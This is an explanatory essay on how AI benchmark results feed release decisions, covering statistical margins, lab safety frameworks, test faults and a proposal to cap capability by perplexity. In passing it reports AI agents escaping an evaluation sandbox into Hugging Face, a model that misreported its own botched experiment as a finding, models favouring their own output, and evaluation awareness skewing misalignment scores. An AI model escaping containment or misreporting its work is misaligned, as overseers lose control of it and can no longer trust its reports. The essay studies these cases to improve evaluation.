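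Evaluators can get better evidence by keeping older models available as reference models and rerunning them whenever the test changes. TNW reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, shortly before the firm rebuilt the index with harder tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published after the rebuild, lists both Astra and Google's new model, Argon, at 53. A reader who compared Argon's 53 with Astra's earlier 61 would have wrongly thought that Google was eight points behind.

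Reference models also help to interpret a new test. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. That result alone could mean that the test was too easy, but the institute also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, though more slowly and at greater cost than GPT-6.2 Astra. The test therefore clearly distinguishes Sol from its successors, although success rates alone barely distinguish the two Astra models from each other.

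One reference model is rarely enough, because conditions can affect it differently from the model whose score is missing. Opus 4.6 lost 0.3 points in Cursor's strict environment and would have been a very misleading stand-in for Opus 4.8. It is safer to use several reference models that differ in ability and developer, and to treat the spread of their score changes as a rough guide to the uncertainty. At least one should be an open model, since the evaluator can save its weights and keep running it even if the provider stops offering it.

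The evaluator should also save the complete sandbox image, the harness code and the grader, because a sandbox rebuilt later from the same instructions may contain newer software. In one SWE-bench Multilingual task, based on a 2019 bug in the data-processing tool jq, Cursor's sandbox contained a copy of jq from after the fix. The agent could not reproduce the bug, concluded that somebody had already fixed it, and went looking for the fix.

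## Deciding on a release when the score may be off

Even after a crossed experiment, a team usually has to decide on a release while still unsure of its scores. Part of that uncertainty comes from chance, and the standard error measures it. The rest comes from conditions the team couldn't match or test. For these, the team has to choose an allowance, the number of points by which the score could plausibly be wrong in the harmful direction.

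The harmful error is an inflated score when deciding on a product launch, and a deflated score when testing for dangerous capabilities. If the new model's sandbox has too little memory, this lowers its score, which makes a launch test too strict but a danger test too lenient.

### A rule for product launches

Many launches don't require proof that the new model is better. It may be cheaper or faster, and the team only wants to know that it isn't noticeably worse. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. Before the test, the team sets the largest loss it would tolerate, m, and it launches if

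d − 1.645 × SE − b > −m

d is the new model's measured gain, SE is the paired standard error, and b is the allowance for conditions that may have favoured the new model. The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only errors in one direction matter.

Suppose the team tolerates a loss of up to 2 points, and the new model gains 1 point with a standard error of 1.1. (All figures in these two rules are invented.) The one-sided 95% lower bound is 1 − 1.8, or −0.8 points, so the model passes. If the new model ran on machines with more memory, which may have added up to 3 points to its score, the bound falls to −3.8 and the model fails.

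More runs wouldn't help, because even with a standard error of zero, the bound would be 1 − 3, or −2, which is the loss the team wanted to rule out. The team has to use matching machines or measure how much the extra memory added to the score.

Working backwards is often easier. This launch passes with any allowance below about 1.2 points, so the team can check whether the known differences in setup could add up to that much. On Terminal-Bench, sandbox limits alone changed one Claude model's score by 6 points. But if both models ran in the same flawed setup, the allowance only needs to cover how much more the flaws helped or hurt one model than the other.

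The rule also rejects many good models. With these figures, a new model exactly as good as the old one would pass only about 57% of the time, even if the test conditions were identical. To raise that to 80%, the team needs a standard error of about 0.8 points. For models like A and B in the earlier examples, that would take about 900 tasks with ten runs per task.

### A rule for dangerous capabilities

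For a danger threshold T, the team considers the danger ruled out only if

s + 1.645 × SE + e < T

where s is the model's score and e is the allowance for weak elicitation. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the model scores 44% with a standard error of 2 points. The upper bound is 47.3%, which is below the threshold. If better prompts, tools or a larger computing budget could add 6 points, the bound becomes 53.3% and the team can't rule the danger out. Again, extra runs with the same harness can't settle it, because 44 plus 6 is already 50.

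Six points may be too little, since changing only the harness moved GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite by far more. The best way to estimate e is to improve the harness several times and measure how much the score rises each time. If the last two rounds added 5 points and then 4, the team has no reason to think the score has leveled off.

Better elicitation doesn't protect against a model that behaves differently because it recognises a test. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports, for example, that scores on Anthropic's automated measure of misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautioned that models had also become more aware of being evaluated, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

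How sure the team needs to be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, L the cost of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, and R the cost of restricting a harmless one. Restricting is the cheaper choice if pL is greater than (1 − p)R, which means

p > R / (R + L)

If missing a danger is 19 times as bad as restricting a model needlessly, the team should restrict the model whenever the probability of danger exceeds 5%. This rule is roughly equivalent to using a 95% bound if the team had no strong expectation before the test. For a capability that could contribute to thousands of deaths, the ratio is surely much higher than 19. A 99% bound uses a multiplier of 2.33 and gives 48.7% in the example, before adjusting for elicitation.

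A company that can switch its product back to the old model within an hour can accept more risk, for example by using an 80% bound. In the launch example, this puts the lower bound at about 0.1 points, so the team would expect a small gain. But the 3-point allowance for mismatched machines still lowers the bound to −2.9, so the mismatch makes more difference here than the confidence level.

### How the companies' safety policies use test results

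OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a policy that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and links them to precautions. These thresholds mostly describe what a model could do or help someone do, so the developer has to judge which benchmark score would indicate that ability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI plans to run "Scalable Evaluations" that take few resources often, and more rigorous "Deep Dives" less often. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the company regards any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as a lower bound on the model's capability.

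A lower bound can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but to show that a model is safely below one, the developer has to add an estimate of how much more a determined user could get out of it. In the rule above, e is that estimate.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating in cybersecurity triggers security controls and, before outside release, safeguards against misuse. The 2025 revision left the responses to a Critical rating for later and didn't describe the capability tests in detail.

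Anthropic has changed its approach more. Its first policy paired capability levels with required safeguards, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's commitment to pause development and deployment if those safeguards weren't ready in time. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, also now out of date, allowed release under the existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, wording that sets a safety margin without giving a number.

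In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Version 3.4 (2026), in effect since July, makes Risk Reports central and sets rules for their contents, redactions and outside review. A test score seems to work more as evidence in a written argument than as an automatic trigger. A precise score is also of little use if people disagree about what the threshold means, and in April Anthropic had to clarify its threshold for AI research and development after readers pointed out unclear wording.

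Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without extra precautions. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind planned "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold that flags a model that may be reaching such a level. Under the original version, if an alert came before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would put deployment or development on hold or take other steps, such as running more precise tests. In a later revision, Google DeepMind (2025) added more detail on the overall assessment, which combines the tests with a search for possible risks and an explicit decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

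An alert threshold is a practical way to build in a margin. In the example above, chance accounts for 3.3 points and weak elicitation for 6, or 9.3 in total. An alert at 40% would cover both, and a score of 44% would trigger it without a last-minute argument about error bars.

None of this wording gives a confidence level or the number of points to allow for weak elicitation. Two developers could follow the same policy, measure the same 44% and reach opposite decisions in good faith. Publishing the margin for error before the test would prevent much of this inconsistency, and regulators have a reason to ask for it. OpenAI (2026) now explains how its safety practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU.

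### Test faults that affected a release

There are few public cases in which a faulty test changed a safety assessment, a safeguard or a release date. More cases may have gone unreported, because a developer that finds a fault before publication can fix it and report only the final result. Most evaluation reports list few of the test settings, so outsiders would struggle to notice a fault that the developer missed.

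In the closest cases, the developer or an outside evaluator had to act on an uncertain result. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, from expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary, but the company was already treating work on monitoring, alignment and containment as more urgent. This follows the logic of the danger rule, since OpenAI didn't wait for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold.

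OpenAI's other stated reason for this urgency was a fault in test conditions. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation that was supposed to isolate them. Although the fault was in containment rather than scoring, it is the clearest public example of a testing fault that influenced a developer's safeguards.

In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to its *People must remain in control of the future*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents. Neither account attributes the pause to a wrong score.

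Evaluators can also reach a conclusion when a measurement fails. METR had no reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could still place the model below OpenAI's Critical threshold because it had other evidence. That evidence would probably not have been enough to rule out the danger if the model had been near the threshold.

For ordinary products the record is slightly better. Anthropic, for example, withdrew its instruction to make Claude write less after a broader evaluation.

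### Equal benchmark scores and unequal work

An accurate benchmark score can still be a poor guide to a release decision if the tasks don't resemble the users' work. Epoch AI tested models on its own work, including designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models' output had to meet the same list of requirements that Epoch AI applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

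In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece they produced if an employee had submitted it, so the scores don't mean the models could take over 65% of the work. The models may also have met mainly the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

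The following month, Hong published results for the next versions of both models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two were roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A company that relied on the index would have considered the models interchangeable and probably bought the cheaper one.

Part of the explanation may be that a single index number hides different strengths. For the earlier pair, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, but software engineering scores of 164 for Astra and 167 for Fable. Epoch AI's own tasks also include a lot of open-ended work that calls for judgement, which is rare in benchmarks because it is hard to grade automatically.

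The 17-point gap comes from one organisation's work and from people's grading of a small number of tasks, so it isn't a general measure of the difference between the two models. The October test had five categories of work. If these counted equally, an 85-point difference in one category alone would produce a 17-point gap in the average. A company with other kinds of work might find a smaller gap or the opposite order, which is a good reason to run a small test of its own.

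An AI model that runs evaluations can produce misleading results. In the October test, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models, and it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In November, Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, so a model shouldn't be the only judge of whether its successor is ready.

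Published rankings can also change before a buyer has made a decision. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* follows three versions of Artificial Analysis' combined index that appeared within about a week of GPT-6 Astra's launch. Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 to 61 in the first version and by 57 to 55 in the second, and they tied at 53 in the third; the firm had replaced some of the tests. A buyer who switches only for a lead of at least three points would have chosen Fable on the first day but had no reason to by the fourth. When the models tied, Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63, and for many buyers that price difference would be a better basis for the choice.

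A buyer can check some launch claims by calculating the most that a difference in test conditions could have changed the score. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with partial credit. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. Even full marks on those nine would close the gap only if Fable scored below about 25% on the other 113. The missing tasks are unlikely to explain the whole lead, but a buyer should still ask for both scores on the same 113.

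### The proposal to base capability limits on perplexity

Because benchmark scores depend on so many conditions, some developers have looked for a measure that avoids most of them. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers compute it after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. For a text of n tokens,

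loss = −(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ and perplexity = exp(loss)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. He suggested that developers adopt common limits and pass each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea. They called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted to use it alongside other evaluations. They would make the first limit depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models.

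The measure has advantages for setting a safety limit, because it needs no harness, sandbox or grader, and no effort to elicit the model's best performance. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two METR staff members who welcomed it. One considers it a much better basis for limits than computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. Kaplan's figures support this, since a limit of 10²⁶ computing operations in training would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

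But perplexity also depends on test conditions, including the text the model has to predict and the tokenizer, the program that splits the text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 500. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5, so the second model looks worse even though it isn't. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this problem. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little unseen text to test on. According to InfoCom, Pachocki accepts that the values are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify them because they come from OpenAI's internal code.

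On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan objected to basing a limit on loss because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. IT之家 gives Kaplan's comparison of several OpenAI models, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

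| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their index scores differ by 22 points, slightly more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale. The effect is smaller for Anthropic's models. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss have index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

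A limit could also change what developers do. Kaplan expects them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to earn points without doing the task properly. Citing Anthropic's response, Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could use the wait to find better training methods. A loss limit is also easy to game, since a developer could stop pretraining just short of it and make up the difference later.

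In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, index scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over exactly. The effect could be smaller, because developers facing a limit would put more work into the methods it doesn't cover.

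Kaplan's argument against using perplexity as the only limit is the stronger one. When deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, the worse error is to underestimate its capabilities, and pretraining loss does this for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. By Mowshowitz's reading, for example, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the measure would have missed most of the company's progress.

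The two companies' positions are closer than this suggests, because OpenAI also wants other evaluations. Kaplan would combine benchmarks of finished models with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. Kaplan would also have developers wait before using a new model to build the next one. These evaluations all have the problems of harness, grading and elicitation that perplexity avoids, so it makes sense to track perplexity alongside them. Perplexity can't show whether a finished model is dangerous, but an unusually large improvement in pretraining is a good reason to start the dangerous-capability tests early.

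### Proceed, rerun, restrict or drop the benchmark

A team can put these rules into practice as follows.

1. **Set the terms.** Before anyone sees a score, write down the tolerated loss or danger threshold, the confidence level, the allowance for test conditions and the number of reruns. A model exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one test, but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three.
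2. **Check the run.** Confirm that the settings match the plan, the reference solutions pass and few attempts crashed. If something broke, repair it and rerun every model, including when the result was welcome.
3. **Proceed** if the result passes with the full allowance, and keep monitoring the model after release.
4. **Rerun** if the result passes only without the allowance, and change the condition under suspicion. In the launch example, the team gives both models the same memory. The new model's gain shrinks from 1 point to 0.4, but the allowance is no longer needed, so the lower bound is −1.4 and the launch can go ahead. In the danger example, a better harness raises the score from 44% to 49%. The upper bound is now 52.3% before any allowance, and the team should treat the model as dangerous. If chance alone is the problem, more runs or more tasks may be enough.
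5. **Restrict the release** if the rerun doesn't settle the question or can't finish in time. A company can offer a new product to a small share of its customers and keep the old model available to them. For a possible danger, the developer should apply the safeguards meant for a model above the threshold and limit access until it has a better test.
6. **Drop the benchmark** if its faults could change the decision and nobody can repair them, if the leading models solve nearly everything in it, or if it keeps contradicting results from the users' real work. The reason should hold whichever model came out ahead, and the team should publish the old scores along with it. Dropping a danger test leaves the question unanswered, so any restrictions stay in place until another test can answer it.
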